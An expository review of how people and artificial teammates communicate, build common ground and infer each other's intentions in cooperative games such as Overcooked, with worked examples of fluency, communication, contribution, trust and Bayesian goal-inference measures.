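# Communication and Shared Understanding Between People and Artificial Teammates in Cooperative Video Games

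## The games, the teams and the basic terms

In a cooperative video game, two or more players share a goal and usually a score. They form a human-agent team when at least one is a person, at least one is an artificial agent, and each acts independently. An artificial agent is a program that observes the game and chooses its own moves. Teammates can come to understand each other by watching each other's actions, sending fixed signals such as a button press, or talking. In a real-time game, they have to do this while play continues.

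In a cooperative cooking game, a person might control one cook and an agent the other, in a narrow kitchen with a tight path around a central counter. The person picks up raw beef and heads for the pan. If the agent's cook is coming the other way, one of them has to give way or both stand still. If the agent is also bringing beef for the same order, one trip is wasted. If each cook leaves it to the other to take the beef off the heat, the pan burns. Being good at cooking doesn't prevent these problems, because the right next move for either cook depends on what the other is about to do.

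### The burger kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a kitchen game for an experiment on talking with an artificial teammate. Each game lasts 500 time steps, and burger orders keep arriving, each with its own countdown. Cooks chop lettuce on a board, fry beef in a pan, put the ingredients on a plate in any order and carry it to the serving spot.

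| Event | Ingredients | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Serve a lettuce burger | bread, chopped lettuce | +15 |
| Serve a beef burger | bread, cooked beef | +20 |
| Serve a beef and lettuce burger | bread, cooked beef, chopped lettuce | +25 |
| Serve a wrong burger, or something that is not a burger | | −10 |
| Miss an order | | −10 |

The three burgers share ingredients by design, so a teammate can't tell which burger a cook is making from one ingredient alone. All three contain bread, and lettuce and beef are each in two. A teammate who guesses wrong may make a second copy of a burger that only one customer ordered. The penalty for serving the copy is 10 points, and the time spent making it is also lost.

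If nobody takes the cooked beef out promptly, the pan catches fire. It can't be used again until a cook puts out the fire with the extinguisher and moves the burnt beef onto a plate. The team loses no points for the fire itself, but if a beef burger order expires in the meantime, it loses 10 points and misses out on the 20 it would have earned.

### The task as a decision problem

Zhang and colleagues write the kitchen as a two-player decentralised Markov decision process, a model with six parts, ⟨S, Aⁱ, Aʰ, ρ, T, r⟩.

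- **S** is the set of states. One state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment: where both cooks stand, what they carry, how far the beef has cooked, how long each order has left.
- **Aⁱ and Aʰ** are the action sets of the agent and the human. Each cook can move in four directions or "interact", which covers picking things up, serving and putting out fires. Messages count as actions too. The person picks from 11 templates, and the agent writes sentences of fewer than ten words.
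- **ρ** gives the probability of each possible starting state.
- **T** is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the kitchen goes from state s to state s′ when the two players take the pair of actions a = (aⁱ, aʰ).
- **r** is the reward, a single number for the whole team. It is 25 at the step when either cook serves a correct beef and lettuce burger, and −10 when an order runs out.

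"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. "Decentralised" means that each player chooses an action at the same moment as the other, without seeing the other's choice. The team's goal is to maximise the expected total reward over all time steps, E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜⁱ, aₜʰ)]. Because both players share the same reward r, an agent in this model cannot do well while its partner does badly.

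*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a decentralised Markov decision process as one in which the players' combined observations determine the state, though each player alone may see only part of it. The burger kitchen is an easier special case, known as a multi-agent Markov decision process, because both players see everything, including each other's position and whatever the other is holding.

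In theory, messages should be pointless when every player sees the whole state. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, classified team problems by what each member can observe and the penalty for sending a message. They showed that when every member sees the whole state, finding the best joint plan is no harder than planning for a single agent, whether or not the members communicate. But the proof assumes that all members hold the same model of the task, know that they all hold it, and follow policies (rules for turning what a player knows into an action) that are designed to fit together. A person who has just met an agent has no guarantee of this. For example, going clockwise round the kitchen counter may be exactly as good as going anticlockwise. Two cooks who see the entire kitchen can each pick a sensible direction and still meet head-on,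 because neither knows the other's plan, which is not part of the state S.

If only the person can see the orders, the model also needs a set of possible observations for each player and a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations. Because the agent cannot see the full state, its policy has to map its whole history of observations to an action. This model is called a decentralised *partially observable* Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and it is far harder to solve. Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with two players, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

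Messages are useful when each teammate sees only part of the game. Pynadath and Tambe showed that if sending messages carries no penalty, no communication policy does better than reporting everything one sees. If those combined reports determine the full state of the game, the problem becomes as tractable as one in which every teammate sees everything. Their model also assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error. Real messages take time to write and read, and the game continues in the meantime. In a cooking game, for example, the beef keeps cooking.

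Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, built harder kitchens in which each cook sees only a small area and only one can see the sign showing the current recipe. In some layouts, that cook can press a button that displays the recipe for a while, but doing so loses points. In others, the cook can convey the recipe only by starting to cook and letting the partner see what goes into the pot. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these layouts to test whether an agent can work out the dish from the ingredients its partner carries.

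### Messages, shared knowledge and trust

Explicit communication is a message that a player sends to inform or direct a teammate, by voice, text, button, icon or ping (a marker placed on the map). Pressing the button for "We need lettuce" is an example. Implicit communication is what a teammate learns from watching a player act. If a person carries lettuce to the chopping board, the agent can rule out the plain beef burger. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) locates implicit information in why a player took an action, as opposed to what the action changed. When a cook chops lettuce while a beef burger order is about to expire, her choice may reveal, for instance, that she expects her partner to handle the beef. The two kinds can be hard to separate, because a kitchen move can also be a message. Gessler and colleagues saw agents that had trained together leave an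 ingredient on the middle counter as a code.

**Common ground** is what the teammates know, and know that they both know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that all collective action depends on it. Knowing that both know is the harder condition to meet. When a pan catches fire, the flames appear on the person's screen and in the agent's data, so both have the information. But if the person cannot tell whether the agent has registered the fire, it is not yet common ground. She and the agent may both run for the extinguisher, or she may leave the fire to an agent that does nothing about it.

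**Grounding** is the work of making sure that a message has been understood well enough for the task. Clark and Brennan divide it into two phases. In the first, one person presents something, and in the second, the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They studied conversation, where a fitting reply counts as evidence. In a cooking game, a fitting move can presumably do the same job. If the person presses "We need lettuce" and the agent's cook turns towards the lettuce, neither has to send another message.

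Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a partner can be in after someone sends a message. In state 0 the partner has not noticed any message. In state 1 the partner has noticed one but not made it out, in state 2 the partner has received the words correctly, and in state 3 the partner understands what the sender meant. An agent could reach state 2 by processing every word of "We need lettuce" and still wrongly conclude that the person is going to fetch some. People try to keep the pair's combined effort low, so they often send a rough message and repair it afterwards. Language models seem to do less of this work. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across sets of recorded dialogues in which models produced fewer grounding acts than people did, as if common ground already existed.

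A **shared mental model** is a sufficient match between teammates' expectations about the task, the roles and each other. Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed the idea in 1993 as a way to study team training. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the research, they described each member as having up to four models, which cover the task, the equipment, the teammates' habits and beliefs, and how the team divides roles and communicates. In the kitchen, both cooks may have come to expect that whoever is nearer the pan takes the beef off, without having to say so or even think about it during play.

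Teammates can share a model that is wrong. If two cooks both expect a burning pan to go out by itself, their models match, but they will lose the pan. Among people, matching models are still associated with better results. The review cites a field study of 71 military combat teams in which the similarity of members' models predicted performance. For teams with an artificial member, the same review found neither consistent terms nor an effective way to measure the match, so the benefit there is reasonable to expect but not established.

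**Theory of mind** is the ability to infer what another is trying to do, believes or expects. One player can have it even if the other doesn't, whereas a shared mental model takes two. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an agent without it, set in a kitchen that serves onion soup. One soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person is plainly going for a plate. An agent that assumes its partner will follow the best plan keeps heading for a plate too, so both fetch plates for one soup and the second pot still lacks an onion. An agent that inferred the person's aim from her movements could have gone for the onion.

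Lindley and colleagues say that an agent "understands" something only in the sense that it maintains certain representations and produces certain actions, and they make no claim about inner experience. Other mental verbs applied to a program, such as "infer" and "expect", are best read the same way.

**Trust** is the willingness to depend on a teammate's actions in the expectation of a good outcome. A person who leaves beef in the pan and goes off to chop lettuce, counting on the agent to take it out, trusts the agent. Her trust may be misplaced, and trust calibration is a separate measure of how well it matches what the agent can do. The 2022 review describes one study of people working with virtual agents in which trust rose along with the quality of the shared models. However, the participants rated that quality themselves, and the correlation doesn't show whether trust or the shared models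 came first.

### Why researchers use games, and which ones

Researchers use these games partly for practical reasons. Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *Two Many Cooks*, point out that a game has a built-in definition of performance, that players who must divide the labour have to interact, and that researchers can track how their communication changes from level to level. The game's clock also adds time pressure, so the experimenter doesn't have to. A score shows what the team achieved but little about how smoothly the two players' actions fit together, which researchers call team fluency and measure separately.

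The most common platform is **Overcooked-AI**, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified research version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five layouts include Cramped Room, where collisions are likely, and Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. The burger kitchen is a redesign of a third layout, Counter Circuit, where the clever move is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

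When an agent trained only with itself plays badly with a person on this platform, misunderstanding is only one possible cause. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately in Counter Circuit, each by playing with itself. The agents averaged 163 points with themselves and 59 with one another. The researchers then repeated the training, this time starting the practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, but the average between agents that had not trained together rose to 140. Most of the original drop in score therefore came from agents reaching situations they had never practised.

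**Overcooked 2** is a commercial game whose richer levels give players different tasks and keep reassigning them. In 2020, a research group turned it into a testbed by deriving measures of individual and team performance from ordinary play and checking that these measures changed with the difficulty of the level. The group did not modify the game. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a comparison of testbeds, ruled out the unmodified version for its own research.

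**Honor of Kings** is a much bigger game, in which two teams of five fight across a map and the first to destroy the enemy's crystal wins. Each player controls one hero out of more than a hundred. Players see their surroundings, a small map of the whole field and a dashboard, but not everything the enemy does. They can signal a plan to teammates by dragging a button onto the small map. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, note that the best agents already controlled their heroes better than the top 1% of human players but still did not work well with human teammates, who could not easily understand what the agents were doing. The assumption that teammates share a single reward also fits this game less well. According to *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), players want to win, but they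 also want a high personal rating, spectacular moments and more resources for their own hero.

The **Minecraft rescue missions** come from a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Three people search for victims in a Minecraft world. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) describes their roles: a medic treats the victims, an engineer clears obstacles and a transporter moves the victims. According to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of the same recordings, each trial lasts 17 minutes, with the first two for planning, and the score depends on the number of rescues. The artificial teammate advises the players but does not carry out rescues itself. The missions therefore provide good evidence on how people talk under pressure and what happens when a machine interrupts them, but much less on how people share a narrow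 corridor with a machine.

Hanabi is a turn-based cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. Hints draw on a stock of eight tokens, so teammates can't tell each other everything. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) cites this restriction as an advantage of the game because it removes many variables that could confound an experiment. Good players get extra meaning from each hint by asking why a teammate chose it over the others, and the turn-based format gives them time to do so. In the burger kitchen, both cooks can see everything, but they move at the same time, and the beef may catch fire before one works out why the other turned left.

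## How teamwork in a game is measured

The score in a cooperative game can stay level while the way the team works changes. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, saw this in one trial of their software for running game experiments in a web browser. In the trial, 23 people each played 20 rounds of the onion soup game in the Cramped Room layout, always with the same artificial partner. The number of soups per round did not change significantly, but the people delivered a growing share of them. The researchers suggest that people preferred finishing a dish to loading onions into the pot, even though this made no visible difference to the total.

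Eighteen pairs of people played the same 20 rounds and improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people with an artificial partner were probably learning too, but their progress hardly showed in the score because the agent could do most of the cooking alone. They present the small trial as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment. Still, the score alone would not have shown the change in roles.

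Researchers therefore also record how the players' actions fit together in time, what they tell each other, who does which job and what they think afterwards. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022), a study of a robot that helps a person pack a box, notes that there is no consensus on which measures are best.

A made-up minute in the burger kitchen can illustrate most of the formulas. The person is idle for 12 of the 60 seconds and the agent for 6, including 3 seconds when both are idle. The person gives eight commands, and the agent carries out six of them. Together they serve two beef burgers and a lettuce burger.

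### Fluency

Most measures of team fluency come from research on robots. The roboticist Guy Hoffman described fluency as a "coordinated meshing of joint activities" and proposed four ways to measure it from the timing of a team's actions. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) explains all four. Researchers report these measures in seconds or as a share of total time.

| Measure | Definition | In the example minute |
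|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | time when the person does nothing | 12 s, or 20% |
| Agent idle time | time when the agent does nothing | 6 s, or 10% |
| Concurrent activity | time when both are active | 45 s, or 75% |
| Functional delay | start of one player's task, minus the end of the teammate's task that it depends on | +2 s for one late pick-up |

Concurrent activity lasts 45 seconds (60 − 12 − 6 + 3). The 3 seconds when both teammates are idle are added back because subtracting each teammate's idle time removes them twice. Isaacson and colleagues measure those 3 seconds separately, as concurrent inactivity, because efficiency is worst when nobody is working.

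If the person finishes chopping lettuce at second 20 and the agent starts to fetch it at second 22, the functional delay is 2 seconds. If the agent had set off with a plate at second 18, the delay would have been −2 seconds, a sign that it had anticipated the end of the chopping. Adding up the delays of a whole game can be misleading because negative delays cancel positive ones. A delay of +2 seconds and one of −2 seconds sum to zero, the same total as two perfectly timed handovers.

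Isaacson and colleagues also propose resource delay, which measures the time between when a player is ready to use something and when it becomes available. If the agent has to wait 3 seconds for the chopping board, the resource delay is +3 seconds. If the lettuce is ready 3 seconds before the agent gets there, the delay is −3 seconds. Chopped lettuce can sit unused, but cooked beef eventually catches fire, so delays of the same length can do very different amounts of harm.

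Measures of concurrent activity depend on what counts as idle. A robot arm at rest is plainly idle, but a cook stuck behind another cook is harder to classify, because the player may be holding down a key the whole time. A cook who wanders round the counter with nothing to do also looks active. *Grip-that-there* (2021), a study of ways to divide tasks between a person and a robot, separates idling from actions towards the goal and from overhead. It found more concurrent activity in a task that needed closer coordination, although one would expect more waiting there. This may be because the robot took longer over each action than the person did. A slow partner can therefore change the amount of concurrent activity even if the two coordinate no better or worse.

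Low idle time can also hide duplicated work. Suppose the agent had spent its 6 idle seconds making a second burger when only one customer had ordered one. Its idle time would have dropped to zero, and concurrent activity would have risen from 75% to 80%. The team would look more fluent, but it would lose 10 points if it served the extra burger.

*Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) compared timing, scores and opinions in the same games. In the study, 125 people played 60-second rounds in the five Overcooked-AI layouts with two agents. One agent estimated which of several strategies the person was following and adapted to it. The other had trained with a single model of average human play. The table compares the teams with each agent.

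| Layout | Soups served | Concurrent activity | Agent idle time | Players' fluency rating | Players preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | more | more | less | higher | adaptive agent |
| Cramped Room | more | more | less | higher | neither |
| Asymmetric Advantages | no clear difference | more | less | higher | neither |
| Counter Circuit | no clear difference | more | less | no clear difference | neither |
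| Coordination Ring | no clear difference | no clear difference | less | no clear difference | other agent |

The agent's idle time fell in every layout, so it did not predict which layouts would see the team serve more soup. In Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, the two cooks were busy at the same time for longer but did not serve significantly more. In Coordination Ring, players preferred the agent that stood idle more. These timing measures evidently do not capture performance, and they are a poor substitute for asking the players.

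Players rated fluency by marking how far they agreed with four statements, such as "Partner X and I coordinated our actions well together", on a five-point scale. The researchers then added up the answers. The answers were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum), which supports combining them but could also mean that players gave the same overall verdict on their partner four times. Two of the statements are about whether the partners understood each other's intentions, so the total mixes timing with theory of mind.

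Hoffman's own questionnaire is broader. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) used eight of its statements, rated from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is "The human-robot team worked fluently together". Others describe the robot as trustworthy, committed to the team's success, or uncooperative. The "uncooperative" rating is reversed, so a 4 becomes a 1.

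Weiss and colleagues tested whether timing affects these ratings by filming a person and a robot working together and varying one or two timing measures at a time. About 50 people rated each set of three videos. For most statements, the evidence pointed against any effect of timing. The clearest exception was the statement that the team worked fluently. Agreement rose when the person and robot were both active 49% of the time instead of 28%, and both inactive 3% of the time instead of 5%. The answers were about 18 times more probable if the videos made a difference than if they did not. Because the two measures changed together, it is unclear which one the viewers noticed.

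Hoffman had run a similar test with videos of a simulated robot. According to Isaacson and colleagues, functional delay correlated most strongly with rated fluency, while robot idle time and concurrent activity had no significant correlation with it. The result for human idle time is less clear, because Weiss and colleagues first report that more idle time correlated significantly with *higher* ratings and later report no effect. Neither test asked the people who did the work. Unlike a viewer, a player may lose an order when a robot gets in the way.

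*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses "teaming fluency" to describe the layout of an Overcooked kitchen, not how well a team plays in it. The term means the share of free floor where a cook can stand without blocking the other, which is 64%, 44% and 20% in the paper's three layouts.

### Communication

Communication frequency is the number of messages in a given time, which in the example minute is eight commands. Communication quality, as Rosero and colleagues define it for a planned study with *Overcooked 2*, is a ratio:

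communication quality = commands the teammate accepts ÷ commands the player gives

In the example, this is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Elsewhere in the same plan, Rosero and colleagues say that the teammate must both acknowledge a command and execute it. If the agent answers a request for lettuce with an emoticon and then doesn't carry it out, the command counts under a loose reading of "accepts" but not under this stricter rule.

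The ratio also falls when an agent rightly refuses a bad command. Suppose the agent ignored two of eight commands, and one of them was to serve a burger whose order had just expired. An agent that obeyed all eight would have scored a perfect 1.0 for communication but lost the team 10 points. One remedy is to count the good commands that the agent carries out plus the bad ones that it refuses, which gives 7 of 8, or 0.875. But then somebody has to judge every command, and one that looks foolish on the recording may have been reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

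The ratio is also awkward to use in other cases. If the person presses "We need lettuce" three times and the agent brings one lettuce, a researcher could count one success in three, count three in three, or treat the presses as a single command. If the agent was already on its way to the lettuce, the command counts as accepted even though it changed nothing. If two players coordinate perfectly by watching each other, they may give no commands, so the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

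The ratio covers only the player's instructions to the teammate, leaving out the teammate's messages and any that merely inform. Zhang and colleagues instead count the messages people choose to send and record their types. This avoids deciding what counts as acceptance, but the count doesn't show whether the messages helped. A high number could come from a talkative team that works well or from a person who has to keep repeating herself.

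### Contribution and failures

To find out who did the work, Zhang and colleagues break each burger down into key events that can happen only once. A beef burger has five: cook the beef, use the beef, use the bread, use a plate and serve. A lettuce burger also has five, with preparing and using the lettuce in place of the beef, and a beef and lettuce burger has seven. The agent's contribution rate is its share of these events:

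CRⁱ = KEⁱ ÷ (KEⁱ + KEʰ) × 100%

KEⁱ is the number of key events that the agent completes, and KEʰ is the number that the person completes. Making the three burgers in the example minute takes 15 key events. If the agent completes 6 of them, its contribution rate is 6 ÷ 15 = 40%.

The formula includes only burgers that the team delivers correctly, so an agent gets no credit for spending 20 seconds putting out a fire and loses none for ruining a piece of beef. Each event also has the same weight, though some take much longer than others. Taking a plate from the station is a single action, while preparing lettuce means fetching it, putting it on the board and chopping it. An agent with a rate of 40% may therefore have done most of the slow work or very little of it.

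Rosero and colleagues take a similar measure, Chef Role Contribution, from CHAOPT, the 2020 test-bed based on *Overcooked 2*. It is the participant's share of Positive Chef Actions, meaning all actions that lead to a finished dish, minus the teammate's share. If the 15 key events stood in for Positive Chef Actions, the result would be 60% − 40% = +20 percentage points, with the plus sign showing that the person did more. With two players and the same list of actions, Chef Role Contribution is always 100% minus twice the teammate's contribution rate, so the two measures give the same information.

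McDonald and Gonzalez counted only deliveries, which correspond to a single key event. Their result shows that people took over more of the last step, but not that they did more of the work overall, since every soup also needs three onions and a dish, and the agent may have taken on more of those jobs in return. A full contribution rate could show whether the two swapped roles or the workload shifted. An equal split isn't necessarily the best one, though. If one cook stands next to the pan and the other next to the serving spot, an uneven split may save both of them a lot of walking.

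Zhang and colleagues measure failures by counting missed orders, wrong dishes and pan fires separately, then adding the counts together. The total can count one mistake twice. If one piece of beef causes a pan fire and a beef order runs out while the pan is out of use, the total rises by two. The events also differ in their effect on the score, because a fire by itself loses no points. The separate counts are therefore more useful than the sum. Several wrong dishes might mean the cooks are confused about who is making what, whereas several fires suggest that each cook expected the other to watch the pan.

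None of these counts identifies the player at fault. When an order expires, the log can show that nobody made the burger, but not whose job it was, because the players may never have agreed who would make it.

### Trust and workload

Researchers usually measure trust by asking players about it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which tests artificial partners in a harder version of Overcooked, uses a survey that players fill in after each four-minute game. They answer five items about trust on a scale from 1 to 7, including "My teammate was trustworthy" and one on whether they felt comfortable depending on the teammate. The five answers can be averaged into a single trust score.

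Some items are hard to interpret. One is the statement that the teammate's actions were "reliable and predictable", but an agent that lets the beef burn every time is predictable and unreliable. Trust scales also overlap with fluency scales. Hoffman's fluency questionnaire, for example, includes a statement that the robot was trustworthy. If a study used it with a trust scale and found that the two scores rose together, part of that correlation would come from asking nearly the same question twice.

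*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns that asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it. The review also cites the view that researchers cannot observe trust directly and have to infer it from what people report or do.

A simple measure of delegation in a cooking game is the number of jobs a player leaves to the agent, divided by the number she could have left. If she has ten chances to walk away from frying beef and does so eight times, her delegation rate is 80%. This measure avoids the problems of wording, but people also delegate for reasons other than trusting the agent. She may have walked away because another order was about to expire, or because she forgot the beef. She may also stay at the pan because she happens to be standing there, rather than because she doubts the agent.

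Measuring trust calibration also requires the agent's success rate. If the agent rescues the beef five times out of the eight, its success rate is 62.5%. The 80% can be higher than this without the person trusting the agent too much. If leaving the pan lets her finish a more valuable burger, it may be sensible to leave it to a mediocre agent every time. Checking whether she delegates more in situations where the agent is more dependable is a better test than comparing the two percentages.

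Researchers also have to ask players about workload, because the game's log records only task load. Rosero and colleagues define a level's task load by what the player has to attend to, and measure the resulting mental effort with two questionnaires. One is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. The 2025 Overcooked survey uses five of its questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. One is "How mentally demanding was the task?" and the others cover time pressure, success, effort and frustration. Researchers have to reverse the success rating before averaging, because success is the only item on which a high rating is favorable. If a player rates mental demand 5, time pressure 6, success 5, effort 5 and frustration 3, the success rating becomes 3 and the average is (5 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 3) ÷ 5 = 4.4.

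The other questionnaire is the Gas Tank Questionnaire, a single item on how much mental capacity a person has left, so a lower answer means a more tired player. Because it is short, Rosero and colleagues plan to use it after every level. Neither questionnaire can separate the effort of cooking from the effort of reading and sending messages. To separate them, a researcher needs to compare games that differ only in their messages.

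### Shared mental models

Shared mental models are the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to capture at least two people's expectations and compare them. A common method is card sorting. Bendell, Williams and colleagues used it with the Minecraft rescue missions in *Participant Game Play Experience Predicts Mental Model Formation* (2023). Participants read the training slides, watched about seven minutes of an experienced team and then sorted 29 cards into at most ten piles. The cards had labels such as "stretcher", "find victims" and "scoreboard".

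The 29 cards make 406 possible pairs. For each pair, a participant scored 1 if she put both cards in the same pile and 0 if she didn't. The researchers then correlated each participant's scores with everyone else's. The average correlation was 0.228 among the 27 people with more experience of video games and 0.098 among the 20 with less. Some of the largest differences between the groups were in how people thought about their teammates. For example, 93% of the more experienced group put "your location" and "teammate locations" in the same pile, compared with 50% of the less experienced group.

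Such a correlation can be low even when both people understand the task. Suppose two cooks sort four cards into piles: lettuce, chopping board, beef and pan. One puts lettuce with the board and beef with the pan because they are used together. The other separates ingredients from equipment. The correlation across the six possible pairs of cards is −0.5, although both cooks may know how to make a burger. If their piles were identical, they might still share a mistake. Bendell and colleagues measured how similar people's ideas were, and their participants had not played the mission or worked with an artificial teammate.

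Researchers can also compare how players rate the same statement. For example, both players might rate "Whoever is nearer the pan takes the beef off" from 1 to 7. One simple similarity score divides the difference between their answers by 6, the largest possible difference, and subtracts the result from 1. Answers of 6 and 2 give 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. Ratings are easy to compare, but they cover only the expectations that the researcher thought to include, which is a central difficulty in measuring mental models, according to the 2022 review. A ready-made list of statements will probably miss a pair's unusual habits, such as leaving a plate on the counter to mean "I'll serve this one".

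Questions asked during play come closer to the moment when expectations matter. The review describes a technique by the engineer Mica Endsley in which the experimenter occasionally pauses a simulation and asks the user about the state of the world. In a cooking game, the researcher could freeze the screen, ask the player what the agent is about to do, and compare the answer with the agent's next move. However, the pause interrupts the coordination being studied, and answering a question about a teammate will probably make the player watch it more closely afterwards.

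All these methods assume that team members can answer questions. An agent that has learned Overcooked by trial and error can choose a move based on the state of the kitchen, but it cannot judge whether "stretcher" belongs with "scoreboard". A researcher could try to translate its internal numbers into human categories, but the result would depend heavily on the translation. The problem exists to some degree with people too, since, according to the review, researchers always end up with a model of someone's mental model rather than the mental model itself.

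An agent with a language model could sort the cards and answer every question, but its answers might not describe how it controls its cook. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' agent, a language model writes a short description of the person's habits every 75 time steps, for example that she seems to choose the orders with the least time left. Fixed rules handle the routine moves, and the language model's plans take over only in particular situations. The model could give the same answer as the person, that the nearer cook should rescue the beef, while the rules sent the agent's cook elsewhere.

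Predictions can avoid this problem because both players can make them in the same form. The adaptive agent Zhao and colleagues built already compares the move each candidate strategy predicts with the move the person makes. A researcher could log how often the agent's best guess is right and, during pauses, ask the person to predict the agent's next job. If the person is right 7 times out of 10 and the agent 5 times out of 10, the two figures are at least comparable. However, they measure only what the players expect each other to do, and two players who predict each other's every move could still disagree about who should fetch the fire extinguisher.

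## Inferring a teammate's intentions from its actions

A person who picks up beef in the burger kitchen is unlikely to be making a lettuce burger, but she could be making either of the other two, and the agent's best next task depends on which one. She also has to infer the agent's intentions from what its cook does, usually without knowing anything about how developers trained the agent.

### Bayes' rule in the burger kitchen

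Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal g after a series of actions a₁ to aₙ:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(aₙ | g)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. P(a | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the action if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the three burgers are equally probable at first, and the person fetches beef and then lettuce. The likelihoods here are invented.

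| | Lettuce burger | Beef burger | Beef and lettuce burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of fetching beef | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Probability after the beef | 0.045 | 0.545 | 0.409 |
| Likelihood of fetching lettuce next | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability after both | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.789 |

The equal priors cancel out, so after the first action the agent divides each likelihood by their sum, 1.10. An agent that acted on this result alone would guess the plain beef burger. For both actions together, the products are 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Their total is 0.285, so the probability of the beef and lettuce burger is 0.225 / 0.285 = 0.79.

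The agent would have learned nothing about the person's goal from seeing her fetch bread. All three burgers need bread, so the likelihood of fetching it might be 0.30 under each. Multiplying each burger's probability by 0.30 and rescaling so that they sum to 1 leaves each at one third. An action is informative only if it is more probable under some goals than others. Fetching bread would be informative if, for example, this person always started her lettuce burgers with it and left it until last for the others.

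The prior can matter as much as the actions. If only one order in ten is for the beef and lettuce burger, and the rest are split equally between the other two burgers, the same two actions give the beef and lettuce burger a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.79.

A real agent needs a source for its likelihoods. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, calculated them by planning. For each job that a cook might be doing, their agent works out how much each possible move would help, a value written Q, and assumes that

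P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, g))

The number β sets how competent the agent assumes its partner to be. If two moves are worth 10 and 8, the agent expects its partner to pick the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 88% when β is 1 and 99.8% when β is 3. With a very high β, a single mistake by the person would lead the agent to almost rule out the job she is really doing.

The agent applies this to ways of dividing the work. With two cooks and two jobs, there are four possible divisions. The cooks take different jobs in two of them and share a job in the other two. The agent gives a prior of zero to jobs that nobody can start yet and a higher prior to quick ones. It updates the probabilities after every move and acts on the most probable division.

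Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of these agents needed an average of 35 time steps. Pairs that started with the same priors but never updated them needed 38, and pairs that updated but initially treated every possibility as equally likely needed 50. On average, the priors therefore saved more time than watching the partner did. Watching helped most when neither cook could make the dish alone and the recipe could be assembled in several orders. In those cases, agents that didn't update often got stuck, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's.

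Wang, Wu and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch six scenes of two agents cooking and judge what each was working on. The agent's probabilities matched these judgements better than the probabilities from four simpler versions did. However, these people only watched and did not play.

Agents that infer intentions also did better in tests with human players. In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020), agents that inferred intentions in a similar cooking game were more effective teammates than agents that did not. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent that predicted the person's next job and chose its own accordingly had the highest average score in all five Overcooked-AI layouts. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) passes its running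 estimate of the teammate's role to a language model, which picks the cook's next action.

### Partners who change strategy

Applying Bayes' rule this way assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the series of actions. That is reasonable for a single burger, but a person may spend two minutes chopping and then decide to serve instead.

TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, allows for such changes. Its developers started with recordings of many artificial cooks. A neural network compressed the recordings into sets of numbers that helped it predict each cook's next actions, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into types of partner. The developers then trained TALENTS to play with every type. When it meets a new partner, it checks how well each type predicts what the partner does and adjusts the type's weight w in two steps:

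1. w ← w × P(a | type)^η, scaled so that the weights add up to 1
2. w ← (1 − α) × w + α/K

K is the number of types, and η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 1, the first step is exactly Bayes' rule. The second step takes a fraction α of the total weight and shares it equally among all the types, in case the partner has switched.

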